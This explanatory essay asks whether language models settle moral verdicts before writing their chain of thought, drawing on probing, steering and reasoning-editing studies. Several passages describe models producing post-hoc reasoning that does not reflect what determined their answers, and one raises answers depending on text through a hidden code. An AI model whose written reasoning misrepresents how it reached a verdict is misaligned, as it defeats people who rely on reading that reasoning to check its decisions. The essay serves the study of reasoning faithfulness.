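# Do language models settle moral verdicts before their reasoning begins?

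## What it means for a verdict to be settled before reasoning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a moral question with or without writing out reasoning first. Asked whether it is acceptable to tell on people, for example, a model can output only "yes" or "no". If the user asks it to think the matter through, it first writes a few sentences, perhaps about loyalty to friends or how serious the offence was. Researchers call those sentences a chain of thought, or reasoning text, and the final answer is the verdict. The reasoning text could be how the model reached its verdict, as most readers assume, or it could explain a verdict that was already settled, meaning that nothing in the text would have changed it. The difference matters to people who ask chatbots for moral advice, and to anyone who hopes to check a model's decisions by reading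 its reasoning.

The question comes from the psychology of human judgment. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, described how people react to a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of birth control, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most listeners immediately said it was wrong and then looked for reasons. They brought up inbreeding and emotional damage, which the story had ruled out, and many finally said they could not explain it but knew it was wrong. Haidt claimed that quick intuition causes moral judgment and that reasoning follows when someone asks for it, so a person defending a verdict is more like a lawyer building a case than a judge looking for the truth. He offered this as a plausible alternative to Lawrence Kohlberg's view that deliberate reasoning makes the decision, and said it was not an established fact. Psychologists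 still dispute it, and Fine's *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* is one published reply.

Several papers on language models have borrowed this picture. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes its vocabulary for moral judgment from the split between rationalists and intuitionists. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) cites Haidt's model as background to a test of whether emotional context shifts a model's ratings. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) also starts from rapid intuition and slower rationalization, but disclaims any structural analogy between human moral cognition and a model's internals. Citing Haidt's model does not test whether it applies to language models. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues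 (2024) gave three models a standard questionnaire on moral reasoning in six languages. They remarked that it would be interesting to test intuition against reasoning in language models, but did not do so themselves.

Haidt defined moral reasoning as conscious mental activity, and his concept of intuition includes emotions. Neither consciousness nor emotion has an agreed counterpart in a language model. But we can still ask whether a model's judgment exists before its reasons, and whether those reasons affect the judgment.

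### From a question to a verdict

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program samples one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A verdict at the end of a paragraph of reasoning is also a token, so its probability can depend on the question and all the reasoning before it.

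A language model passes text through a stack of layers to produce probabilities for the next token. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. These draw on everything earlier in the text, so the activations at the last token of the prompt contain whatever the model has computed about the question before it writes anything.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded models' activations at exactly that point, at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They gave the models four yes-or-no tasks: whether a social act is acceptable, whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Only the first is a moral task. Its items, such as "telling on people", come from Social Chemistry, a collection of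 everyday social norms.

Five of Cox and colleagues' six models are small, instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Their developers trained them to follow instructions but not to reason at length before answering, so they write out steps because they are prompted to. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, is a reasoning model. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to write extended reasoning before answering, and reward them for how well they do the task. That training puts direct pressure on the reasoning text to be useful, so a finding about instruction-tuned models may well not apply to reasoning models. Cox and colleagues suspect that in reasoning models most of the computation behind the answer happens in the reasoning text.

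### Why "settled" needs a definition

Suppose the sampling step always takes the most probable token, a setting known as greedy decoding or temperature 0. Nothing random is left. The first word of reasoning depends only on the prompt, the second depends on the prompt and the first word, and so on down the page. Write *q* for the prompt, *r* for the reasoning text and *v* for the verdict:

*r* = R(*q*), and *v* = V(*q*, *r*) = V(*q*, R(*q*)).

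The verdict is a function of the prompt alone, so in this sense every verdict is settled before the reasoning begins. The same is true of the answer to a long multiplication that the model gets right only by writing out the intermediate lines. Being settled in this sense therefore doesn't tell us whether the model uses its reasoning to reach the verdict.

In practice, a model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies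 with traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. When the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, minor rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy. So a model can always give the same answer to the same prompt, and that answer can still depend on the reasoning text it generates first.

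### Four senses, four experiments

A useful definition of "settled" has to describe how the verdict depends on the model's state before reasoning and on the reasoning text that follows. At least four definitions do this, and each is tested by a different experiment.

| Sense | The verdict is settled if… | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | an observer can predict it from the activations before the first word of reasoning | Train a linear probe (a simple classifier) on those activations and try it on new questions |
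| Same as the forced answer | the model gives the same verdict when it must answer at once | Put each question with and without reasoning and compare the two verdicts |
| Robust | it stays the same when someone removes the reasoning text or makes it argue the other way | Edit the reasoning text and let the model finish |
| Causal | the state before reasoning brings it about | Steer: add a chosen vector to the activations during generation and see whether the answer changes |

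Cox and colleagues use "post-hoc reasoning" for reasoning text written after the answer has in effect been determined, but the term can shift in meaning among all four. The four do not always hold together, and most of the examples of this come from Cox and colleagues' own data.

A probe can predict a model's verdict before the reasoning begins, even when changing the reasoning would change the verdict. Cox and colleagues tested probes on an anachronism task, in which one item has a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. The probes predicted the models' answers before the reasoning with an AUC between 0.988 and 1.000. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case; 0.5 is guessing.) The researchers then took 50 correct answers per model and replaced the reasoning with a near copy edited to imply the opposite answer. This changed 52 to 78 percent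 of the answers, depending on the model.

A model's forced answer, given without reasoning, can match its final verdict even when contrary reasoning would overturn that verdict. On the same task, Gemma 2 9B was right 87.4 percent of the time without reasoning and 87.8 percent with it. Two answers to a yes-or-no question can differ only if one of them is wrong, so the two sets of answers differ on at most 12.6 + 12.2 = 24.8 percent of questions. At least three quarters of the verdicts therefore matched the answers the model gave without reasoning, yet contrary reasoning overturned 70 percent of the verdicts sampled.

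On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B's answers survived the removal of its reasoning, but there is little other evidence that they were settled beforehand. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, none of the 50 answers changed. However, the probe reached only 0.690, and accuracy fell from 83.2 to 72.4 percent when the model had to answer without reasoning in a separate run, so at least 10.8 percent of the verdicts differed from the forced answer. A difference in the prompts reconciles the two results. The dots prompt kept the reasoning in its four worked examples, while the no-reasoning prompt removed it, which Cox and colleagues note probably makes the dots version easier. They also drew the 50 questions only from those the model had already answered correctly. Contrary reasoning changed 30 percent of the answers in this same case, so surviving the removal of reasoning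 is a much weaker property than surviving contradiction.

A verdict that a probe can read also need not cause the model's answer. For GPT-OSS 20B, the anachronism probe scored above 0.9, but steering along the probe's direction changed the answer hardly more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. The reasoning text may determine the answer in that model, or, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge, the vector may have been the wrong tool.

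In the reverse case, the early state causes the verdict even though the forced answer differs from it. In a hypothetical example, a model asked about telling on people might answer "acceptable" when forced, while its state before reasoning also favours opening with the harm done to the person reported. The reasoning then moves from that harm to others and, after six sentences, reaches the verdict "not acceptable". The early state produced that verdict through the reasoning text, and the forced answer would not have predicted it.

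These cases are hard to tell apart by reading the text. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered no when asked about "telling on people". When the researchers added a vector pointing towards "yes", it equated telling on people with whistleblowing, called it commendable and answered yes. Someone who saw only the second reply would find a short, orderly argument followed by its conclusion.

Verdicts changed less on the moral task as a whole than on any other task. Across the five instruction-tuned models, removing the reasoning changed 0 to 2 percent of the answers, and contrary reasoning changed 10 to 38 percent. That fits a verdict formed early. But many Social Chemistry items are as simple as "keeping things clean" and leave hardly anything to reason about, so we should not expect the same figures on a real dilemma.

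### Flip rate and noise floor

All of these experiments except the probe rely on counting changed verdicts. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two conditions. Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 dilemmas, once asking for an immediate answer and once asking it to reason first, and 10 verdicts differ. The flip rate is 10 percent, but reasoning may not have caused those changes, because the model's answers are sampled randomly. If the researcher runs the immediate-answer prompt a second time, unchanged, perhaps 8 verdicts differ anyway. That 8 percent is the noise floor, and a flip rate of 10 percent is barely distinguishable from no effect. A flip rate of 24 percent would be clearer evidence that reasoning changed verdicts.

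Real moral verdicts show about this much noise. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or dropping a sentence, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, compared with an average noise floor of 8.3 percent. Retelling the same quarrel from a different point of view flipped 24.3 percent.

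Trivial edits flipped 8.2 percent of DeepSeek V3's verdicts, which is below its noise floor of 13.4 percent because the two figures are counted differently. The noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all agree, whereas the flip rate compares one new verdict with the most common of those three. If a model departs from its usual verdict once in twenty runs, three runs will all agree only about 86 percent of the time. That gives a floor of 14 percent, although any single new run has only a 5 percent chance of differing from the usual verdict. The published floor is therefore a generous allowance for noise, yet GPT-4.1 exceeded it, with 7.3 percent of verdicts flipped by trivial edits against a floor of 3.9 percent, a result hidden by averaging over models.

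Noise is also uneven across dilemmas. van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of them 15 times each and computed a normalized entropy for each model and dilemma:

NE = −(1 / log *K*) Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *K* = 5 is the number of possible verdicts and *p*ₖ the share of runs that ended in verdict *k*. A score of 0 means that all the runs agreed, and a score of 1 that they spread evenly over the five verdicts. Fourteen runs one way and one the other give about 0.15, close to DeepSeek's average of 0.157; GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043. At a score near 0.05 their fitted model predicts that a reworded dilemma flips with a probability of 0.15 to 0.25, and at 0.4 with a probability of 0.35 to 0.55. On dilemmas of the second sort a model has no single initial leaning that reasoning could confirm or overturn. It has odds, and an experimenter who wants to know what reasoning did to them has to run both conditions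 many times.

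## Three views of what the reasoning does

Researchers describe three ways a model's reasoning text could relate to its verdict. On the rationalization view, the model has in effect reached its verdict by the end of the prompt, and the reasoning text justifies it. On the computation view, the model reaches its verdict by writing the reasoning. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts these two views as "CoT-as-rationalisation" and "CoT-as-computation", where CoT stands for chain of thought. On the leaning view, the model starts out favouring one verdict, and the reasoning can confirm or overturn it. Most of the arguments come from work on arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and some are weaker when applied to moral questions.

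### The verdict comes first

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) conclude that post-hoc reasoning might still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. But because the reasoning doesn't change the answer, they see no strong reason to believe the description is accurate.

Cox and colleagues use efficiency to explain why a model would write reasoning that makes no difference to its answer. A model can use only a limited amount of computation on a reply. If it already gives one answer a high probability when it finishes reading the question, deriving that answer from scratch uses computation and will seldom change the result. They expect models will therefore tend to write less reasoning when they are confident and to discount reasoning that contradicts a confident first answer, both of which count as post-hoc reasoning.

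A model can do better by keeping its first answer when its written reasoning contradicts it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first answer to a yes-or-no question is right 95 percent of the time and the reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. The two disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The first answer is right and the reasoning wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5 percent of cases, and the reverse holds in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5 percent. So when they disagree, the first answer is right about 68 percent of the time. More generally, on a yes-or-no question, keeping the first answer after a disagreement is the better bet exactly when it is more reliable than the reasoning, whether or not the errors are independent.

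That condition also limits the argument, because on questions where writing out the steps makes a model more accurate, *r* is larger than *p*, and the efficient policy is to follow the reasoning. Cox and colleagues accept that when the early belief is wrong, the same habit leads the model to invent premises that support it, or to state true premises and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

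A further problem is that many moral questions have no agreed answer against which to measure *p* or *r*. A model may still give "not acceptable" a high probability for some act because most of the text it learned from condemns that act. If the aim is to match what people generally say, further reasoning will add little. On a contested question, though, the same confidence could stop the model from using a good argument, and there would be no agreed answer to reveal the mistake.

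van Nuenen and Sachdeva apply the rationalization view directly to moral judgment. They first suggest that a model's explanations may be "verdict-conditioned rationalizations", meaning text written to fit a verdict, and by the end of their paper they recommend treating them that way. Their reason is that the explanations' moral vocabulary and degree of hedging shift together with changes to the format of the question. But their standard prompt asks for the verdict first and a paragraph of explanation second. The verdict is already on the page when the explanation starts, so the model computes every word of the explanation with the verdict in front of it. That makes the description almost true by construction, and it tells us little about reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The shift in vocabulary doesn't decide the matter either, since if reasons produced the verdicts, we would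 also expect different verdicts to come with different reasons.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) defend the rationalization view even for reasoning models, to which the efficiency argument might seem to apply least because their developers train them to deliberate. They argue that a reasoning model can encode a choice before it deliberates in text, and that the text then often rationalizes the choice. They studied the choice of whether to call an external tool, such as a function that sets the volume of a music player. That choice depends largely on whether a suitable tool is on the list, which a model could plausibly check while reading the prompt. Judging a dispute between two people with a long history may take more than such a check.

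### The reasoning makes the verdict

The main argument for the computation view is that a model can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps in the single pass that produces a token, because the number of layers is fixed. Each layer does a great deal of work, but it does that work in parallel.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a task in which the model receives the links of two separate chains, for example D→F, A→C, B→D and C→E, and has to say where the chain starting at A ends. The model must find that A leads to C before it can look up C and find E. With long enough chains, it cannot produce the answer in a single pass. If it writes down "A leads to C", the next pass can read C from the text and needs only one more lookup.

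In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) calls the reasoning tokens a bottleneck. The late layers' output at one token can reach the early layers only through the token the model writes. Anything passed from one sequential step to the next must therefore go through the text, though it might be disguised there.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that models can do better on certain tasks after a row of dots or learned "pause" tokens. Some of the benefit of reasoning text may therefore come from the extra computation that any tokens allow, regardless of their meaning. nostalgebraist replies that a model needs special training to benefit from dots, and that dots carry no information from one step to the next, so they allow more computation in parallel but no more sequential steps.

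Theorists have proved versions of the serial argument. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a model with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰ if it writes no reasoning text. Problems in this class can be solved by circuits of moderate size whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. With *T* steps of reasoning, the model can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size *T* can solve. The result concerns what happens as inputs get longer, so it doesn't establish whether a particular 300-word dilemma is too hard for the model to solve in one pass.

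Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a figure on real models. The three Google DeepMind researchers break a network's computation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and ask how many of them must happen one after another. Formally, the depth of a function *f* is

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (the length of the longest path through *C*),

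where *C* ranges over circuits that compute *f* and are not unreasonably large. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between two points that a person can read, such as the prompt and the next token. For a standard model it grows no faster than *L*(log *T* + log *D*), where *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the length of the activation vectors. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, they calculate an upper limit of 11,662 operations in a row at the longest input it accepts. Most of those are the routine arithmetic of running the layers, so 11,662 operations should not be read as 11,662 steps of an argument. But every written token starts another pass, and reasoning text therefore lifts the limit.

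A model could therefore gain from using its reasoning text, and reinforcement learning is a reason to think that it learns to do so. In one common form, a program samples several responses to the same question, checks each final answer against the known one, and adjusts the model to make the high-scoring responses more likely. If the question is too long for one pass, those responses will mostly be ones that write out useful intermediate steps and take the answer from them. Training then reinforces both writing the steps and relying on them later. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves a result of this kind for the task of following chains, but the result holds "Only With the Right Data", in the words of the full title.

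The proviso matters because, as *CRoS* (2026) explains, two responses with the same final answer earn the same reward, however different their reasoning. A model that could have answered immediately still earns the full reward for reasoning that had no effect on its answer. *CRoS* therefore adds a second reward, given only for correct responses, that is larger when the answer depends more strongly on the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the same objection and distinguishes causally important reasoning, which the answer depends on, from verifiable reasoning, which an outsider could follow to the same answer. An answer can depend heavily on text that is vague or skips key steps, so even a successful argument from reinforcement learning would not show that a reader can check how the model reached its verdict.

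The argument is weaker still for moral verdicts, because rewards of this kind need a known answer and a real dilemma often has none. A reasoning model that relies on its text when it judges a family quarrel may be carrying over a habit that training rewarded in mathematics. That is plausible, but the proof about following chains doesn't cover it.

### Do moral questions need steps?

To judge a one-line norm such as "keeping things clean", the model only has to recognize the act and recall what people think of it, and the serial argument gives no reason to expect that this requires written reasoning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) concludes that written reasoning helps mainly with calculation and manipulating symbols, and has limited benefit on "soft reasoning" such as common sense. If judging everyday acts is soft reasoning, this finding makes the computation view less plausible for those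 judgments.

Real dilemmas involve more considerations. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit posts, a man says his girlfriend asked him to make her an Earl Grey. He has often seen caffeine give her severe anxiety, so he asked whether she was sure and tried to gently dissuade her. Now she feels judged and worries that she couldn't talk to him if she did get anxious. A fair verdict has to consider her right to choose, his concern for her, her past reactions to caffeine, how he asked the question and how it affected her trust in him.

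This is a lot to consider, but having many considerations isn't the same as needing many steps. Suppose the verdict depends on a weighted sum, in which each consideration *x*ᵢ counts for or against him with weight *w*ᵢ:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

To weigh *n* considerations, a circuit can do all the multiplications at once and then add the results in pairs, which takes about log₂ *n* rounds of addition, or four rounds for sixteen considerations. A model that computes in parallel is well suited to this sort of weighing, so if moral judgment works that way, one pass may be enough even for a many-sided dilemma.

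Reasoning has to go in steps when one consideration depends on another. Imagine that the girlfriend had once asked him to talk her out of caffeine. Whether his nudge was overbearing then depends on whether that request still stands. That depends on whether she withdrew it by asking for the tea, which may depend on what she meant by the request. Dilemmas that depend on predictions are similar, because we have to work out what each person would do in response to the other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that shallow circuits probably can't solve the general problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain results. Still, a large model may well be able to handle three or four linked questions in one pass, and nobody has shown that an ordinary moral dilemma requires more than one pass can do.

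A model might also use reasoning that it doesn't need. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports something like this from an experiment on hints, where models wrote out steps that they could have done silently, so writing them out seemed optional. The computation view of moral verdicts can therefore be true even if the serial argument doesn't apply. But the limits of a single pass would then not support the view, so it would need direct evidence that changing the reasoning changes the verdict.

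In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model has to derive honesty as it would derive a proof. In their dilemmas, being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and you will lose a raise if you correct the mistake. They conclude that reasoning plays a fundamentally different role in moral decisions than in mathematics. On their account, reasoning moves the model from less stable answers to more stable ones, and the written arguments cannot fully explain this effect.

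### A leaning that reasoning can overturn

That account belongs with the leaning view because it starts from an early preference that may or may not last. Philosophers call a belief defeasible if a person is entitled to hold it until there is good reason to give it up. A model might hold an initial leaning in roughly this way, keeping it unless the reasoning produces something against it.

Log-odds give a simple way to write this down. If *P* is the probability that the model gives to "acceptable", its log-odds are ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), which is zero at 50 percent, positive above that and negative below. Let *l*₀ be the log-odds before any reasoning, and *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on the amount by which each sentence of reasoning shifts them. Then

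final log-odds = *l*₀ + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ.

A model that starts at 60 percent "acceptable" has log-odds of about 0.4, so one fairly weak objection could reverse its verdict. At 90 percent, the log-odds are about 2.2, and the reasoning has to shift them more than five times as far to reverse the verdict. On the rationalization view, the *e* terms are negligible or nearly always have the same sign as *l*₀. On the computation view, *l*₀ is close to zero whenever a question needs step-by-step reasoning. On the leaning view, *l*₀ can be any size and should differ between questions and between models.

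In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) argue that on mathematics, general knowledge and logic puzzles, a model's answer depends more on its reasoning text as the task gets harder for that model. The same question can be hard for one model and easy for another. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, most of the eleven models had to write out multi-digit multiplication, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed to. Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often the model gets the answer right, which won't work for contested moral questions. The nearest substitute is probably how often the model reaches the same verdict when given the same dilemma again.

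A leaning can also be too hard to defeat. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability *p*₀ before reasoning and *p*₁ afterwards. If it weighs considerations fairly, its starting point should not predict the direction in which it will move, so the average of *p*₁ over all cases that start at *p*₀ should be *p*₀ itself:

E[*p*₁ | *p*₀] = *p*₀.

Probability theorists call this the martingale property. A model that starts at 70 percent and regularly ends near 85 percent violates it, because its reasoning predictably strengthens the view it already favoured. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how far models depart from the property, and reports that they entrench their first beliefs more on value-laden debates from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView than on forecasting questions. The result suggests that models revise their leanings less readily on questions of value than on questions of fact. This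 gives some support to the rationalization view of moral judgment, although the test covers contested opinions in general, not only moral ones.

Even if a model knows its answer before it reasons, nostalgebraist argues, that is not a fault in itself. In nostalgebraist's example, an experimenter asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris. A machine then takes over your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the language most commonly spoken in Paris is... The machine then switches off, and you have to supply the last word. "Italian" would fit what you just said but would be false. "French" would be true, but the experimenter would call you unfaithful because your answer didn't follow from your stated reasons. A model is in the same position when researchers replace its reasoning with a corrupted version and check whether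 its answer changes.

The reply also covers reasoning that nobody has tampered with. Whether the answer depends on the reasoning text is a separate question from whether the text accurately explains the answer. Both can come from the same earlier computation, so the text may be accurate even though deleting it would not change the answer. Conversely, the answer might depend on the text through a hidden code that a reader would miss.

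This defence works well for moral verdicts that hardly anyone disputes. If someone gives a model a clever argument that tormenting an animal for fun is fine, we want it to keep its first answer, just as we want it to say "French". The Earl Grey case has no such settled answer. A model that keeps its first verdict there, whatever considerations come up in its reasoning, begins to look like Haidt's lawyer. Counting unchanged verdicts can't separate these two cases, because the count doesn't measure how good the opposing argument was.

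### Where the views predict different results

- A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt should predict the verdict on hard dilemmas about as well as on simple norms if the verdict comes first, should do little better than guessing wherever the model needs its reasoning, and should lose accuracy gradually as dilemmas get harder if the model has only a leaning.
- If the model has already decided, the probe should predict its verdict better than a classifier that sees only the wording of the question, whereas on the computation view the probe may detect nothing more than what the question is about.
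- Steering the early state should change the verdict even when the reasoning text stays the same if that text is only a justification, should work only by changing the text if the text produces the verdict, and should work most easily on close questions if the model has a leaning.
- Asking for the explanation before the verdict should change few verdicts beyond the noise floor on the rationalization view, many on the computation view, and mainly those on contested dilemmas on the leaning view.
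- Extended reasoning should hardly ever reverse a forced answer if the verdict comes first, should often reverse it if the forced answer was little more than a guess, and should reverse it less often the stronger the initial leaning was.
- When the verdict stays the same, the rationalization view predicts that someone could cut or replace the reasoning text without consequence, the computation view that the text contains steps the verdict depends on, and the leaning view that the answer varies with the dilemma and the model.

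## Reading the verdict from activations before the first word of reasoning

The first prediction, about a probe at the end of the prompt, is the easiest to test. Cox and colleagues used four tasks with 1,000 questions each. Most of what we know about reading moral verdicts in advance comes from the one moral task, Social Chemistry.

### Building the probe

Every prompt opens with four worked examples that include reasoning, followed by a new question with two options, (A) and (B), one meaning yes and the other no. Cox and colleagues shuffled which letter meant yes from question to question, and afterwards translated the model's letter back into "yes" or "no". Without the shuffling, a probe that detected only a preference for the letter B could have appeared to detect a verdict.

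The models generated their reasoning and answers at temperature 0.7, so both were partly random. Cox and colleagues used 500 questions to build each probe and the other 500 to test it.

Take one layer of one model. For each training question *i*, let *x*ᵢ be the activations at the colon that ends the prompt. Cox and colleagues sorted these vectors by the answer that the model eventually gave, and averaged each group:

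*μ*(yes) = (1/*n*(yes)) Σ *x*ᵢ, summing over the questions that ended in "yes",

*μ*(no) = (1/*n*(no)) Σ *x*ᵢ, summing over the questions that ended in "no".

The probe is the difference between the two averages:

*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no).

It points from the typical "no" question towards the typical "yes" question. To score a test question *j*, they took the cosine of the angle between its activations and the probe, which is high when the two point the same way:

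*s*ⱼ = cos(*x*ⱼ, *w*) = (*x*ⱼ · *w*) / (|*x*ⱼ| |*w*|).

In a made-up example where the activations are only two numbers, a "yes" average of (3, 1) and a "no" average of (1, 2) give the probe *w* = (2, −1). A test question with activations (2, 1) has a dot product with the probe of 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. Dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths, √5 × √5, gives a score of 3/5 = 0.6. A question with activations (1, 3) scores −0.14, so it ranks as less likely to end in "yes". Real activations have more than a thousand numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

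Each question has more activation values than there are training questions, so a flexible classifier could fit all 500 training answers even if they had been assigned at random. Only the score on the other 500 questions therefore counts. Cox and colleagues repeated the procedure at every layer and reported the layer with the highest test score. This inflates the results a little, since the best of several dozen scores is probably partly due to luck. Luck can hardly affect the score on the moral task, but it might add a few hundredths on logical deduction.

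### From scores to an AUC

The scores have no natural dividing line between "yes" and "no", so Cox and colleagues measured how well they put the questions in order. The AUC compares every test question that ended in "yes" with every one that ended in "no":

AUC = (pairs in which the "yes" question scores higher) / (*n*(yes) × *n*(no)),

and a tie counts as half a pair. Say that three "yes" questions score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two "no" questions score 0.5 and 0.1. That makes six pairs. The 0.8 and the 0.6 each beat both "no" scores, which gives four pairs in the right order. The 0.3 beats 0.1 but loses to 0.5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

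This differs from the share of verdicts that the probe gets right. In the example, a cut-off at 0.4 sorts three of the five questions correctly, and no cut-off sorts more than four.

An AUC can also be nearly perfect when the prompt leaves a fair number of verdicts unsettled. Imagine a model that is certain to answer "yes" on 45 percent of acts and "no" on another 45 percent, and is equally likely to give either answer on the remaining 10 percent. If the probe gives those undecided acts middling scores, it can only misrank pairs in which both acts were undecided, which make up 1 percent of all pairs. It ranks half of those correctly by chance, so its AUC is 0.995.

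### The moral task

The AUC on Social Chemistry was between 0.993 and 0.998 in all five instruction-tuned models. On logical deduction, where the model reads clues about the order of three objects and checks a claim about them, the AUC was between 0.688 and 0.878. The table shows these figures from Cox and colleagues next to the models' accuracy with and without reasoning.

| Model | Moral: accuracy without → with reasoning (%) | Moral: AUC | Logic: accuracy without → with reasoning (%) | Logic: AUC |
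|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6 → 81.2 | 0.996 | 62.4 → 62.2 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.8 → 88.6 | 0.996 | 65.4 → 89.6 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 85.8 → 85.4 | 0.993 | 64.2 → 67.6 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.0 → 86.6 | 0.998 | 72.4 → 83.2 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.0 → 86.4 | 0.998 | 78.4 → 88.6 | 0.778 |

Accuracy on the moral task measures agreement with the Social Chemistry labels, which record how people judged the acts. The probe has to predict the model's own verdicts, including those that differ from the labels. After reasoning, 13.6 percent of Qwen 2.5 7B's verdicts differed. A probe that only sorted the acts by their labels would have had an AUC of about 0.86 (if the differences were equally common among "yes" and "no" verdicts), well below the actual probe's 0.998. So the probe picked up something about how this particular model would judge, though it may have detected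 features of the act rather than a decision.

These scores are very high, but reasoning could still decide some of the verdicts. If the undecided acts are like those in the imaginary model above, an AUC between 0.993 and 0.998 is compatible with 6 to 12 percent of verdicts being toss-ups when the reasoning starts. The true share may well be lower, since removing the reasoning changed at most 2 percent of the answers that Cox and colleagues sampled on this task.

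The worked examples could also have made the verdicts easier to predict. By the time the model reaches the colon, the prompt has given it four similar questions with answers and everything it needs to judge the fifth in the same style. People who ask a chatbot for advice don't usually supply examples, and their questions are rarely as short as three words.

### Why probes do best where reasoning helps least

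Qwen 2.5 7B was right on 87.0 percent of the moral questions when it answered directly and on 86.4 percent when it reasoned first, so reasoning didn't improve its accuracy. To answer directly, the model has to get from the question to a verdict in a single pass. Its ability to do this likely explains both the lack of improvement and the high AUC, since the information behind the verdict can already be present at the colon, before any reasoning. When the model can't reach a verdict in a single pass, that information isn't there for a probe to find, and reasoning can help.

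The averages over the five models fit this explanation. Reasoning changed accuracy by −0.2 points on moral norms, 1.2 on anachronisms, 9.4 on sports and 9.7 on logical deduction. The average AUCs, in the same order, were 0.996, 0.996, 0.910 and 0.748.

It works less well for individual models. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24.2 points) yet has the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and has the lowest. The smaller model was right only about 62 percent of the time with or without reasoning, which suggests that it was partly guessing, and no probe can predict a guess that depends on random sampling. A low AUC may therefore mean that the verdict forms during the reasoning, or that the model never had a firm basis for it.

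Qwen 2.5 7B's results on anachronisms are stranger. Its accuracy rose from 75.2 to 87.0 percent with reasoning, so at least 11.8 percent of its answers differed from those it gave without reasoning. Yet the probe predicted the answers after reasoning with an AUC of 1.000, so it detected more than the answer the model would have given without reasoning. Perhaps the early state already determined the outcome of the reasoning, or perhaps the different wording of the two prompts put the model in different states.

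### The reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B

Cox and colleagues tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. They found a considerably lower AUC in it than in the instruction-tuned models on Social Chemistry, the moral task, and on every other task except anachronisms. They publish these scores as curves over the model's layers and give no figure for Social Chemistry, so the size of the drop is uncertain, and the AUC could be far below 0.996 but still well above chance.

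The drop fits their suspicion that reasoning models mostly work out an answer in the reasoning text. If so, the models would have to be doing this by default on one-line norms, which don't require it.

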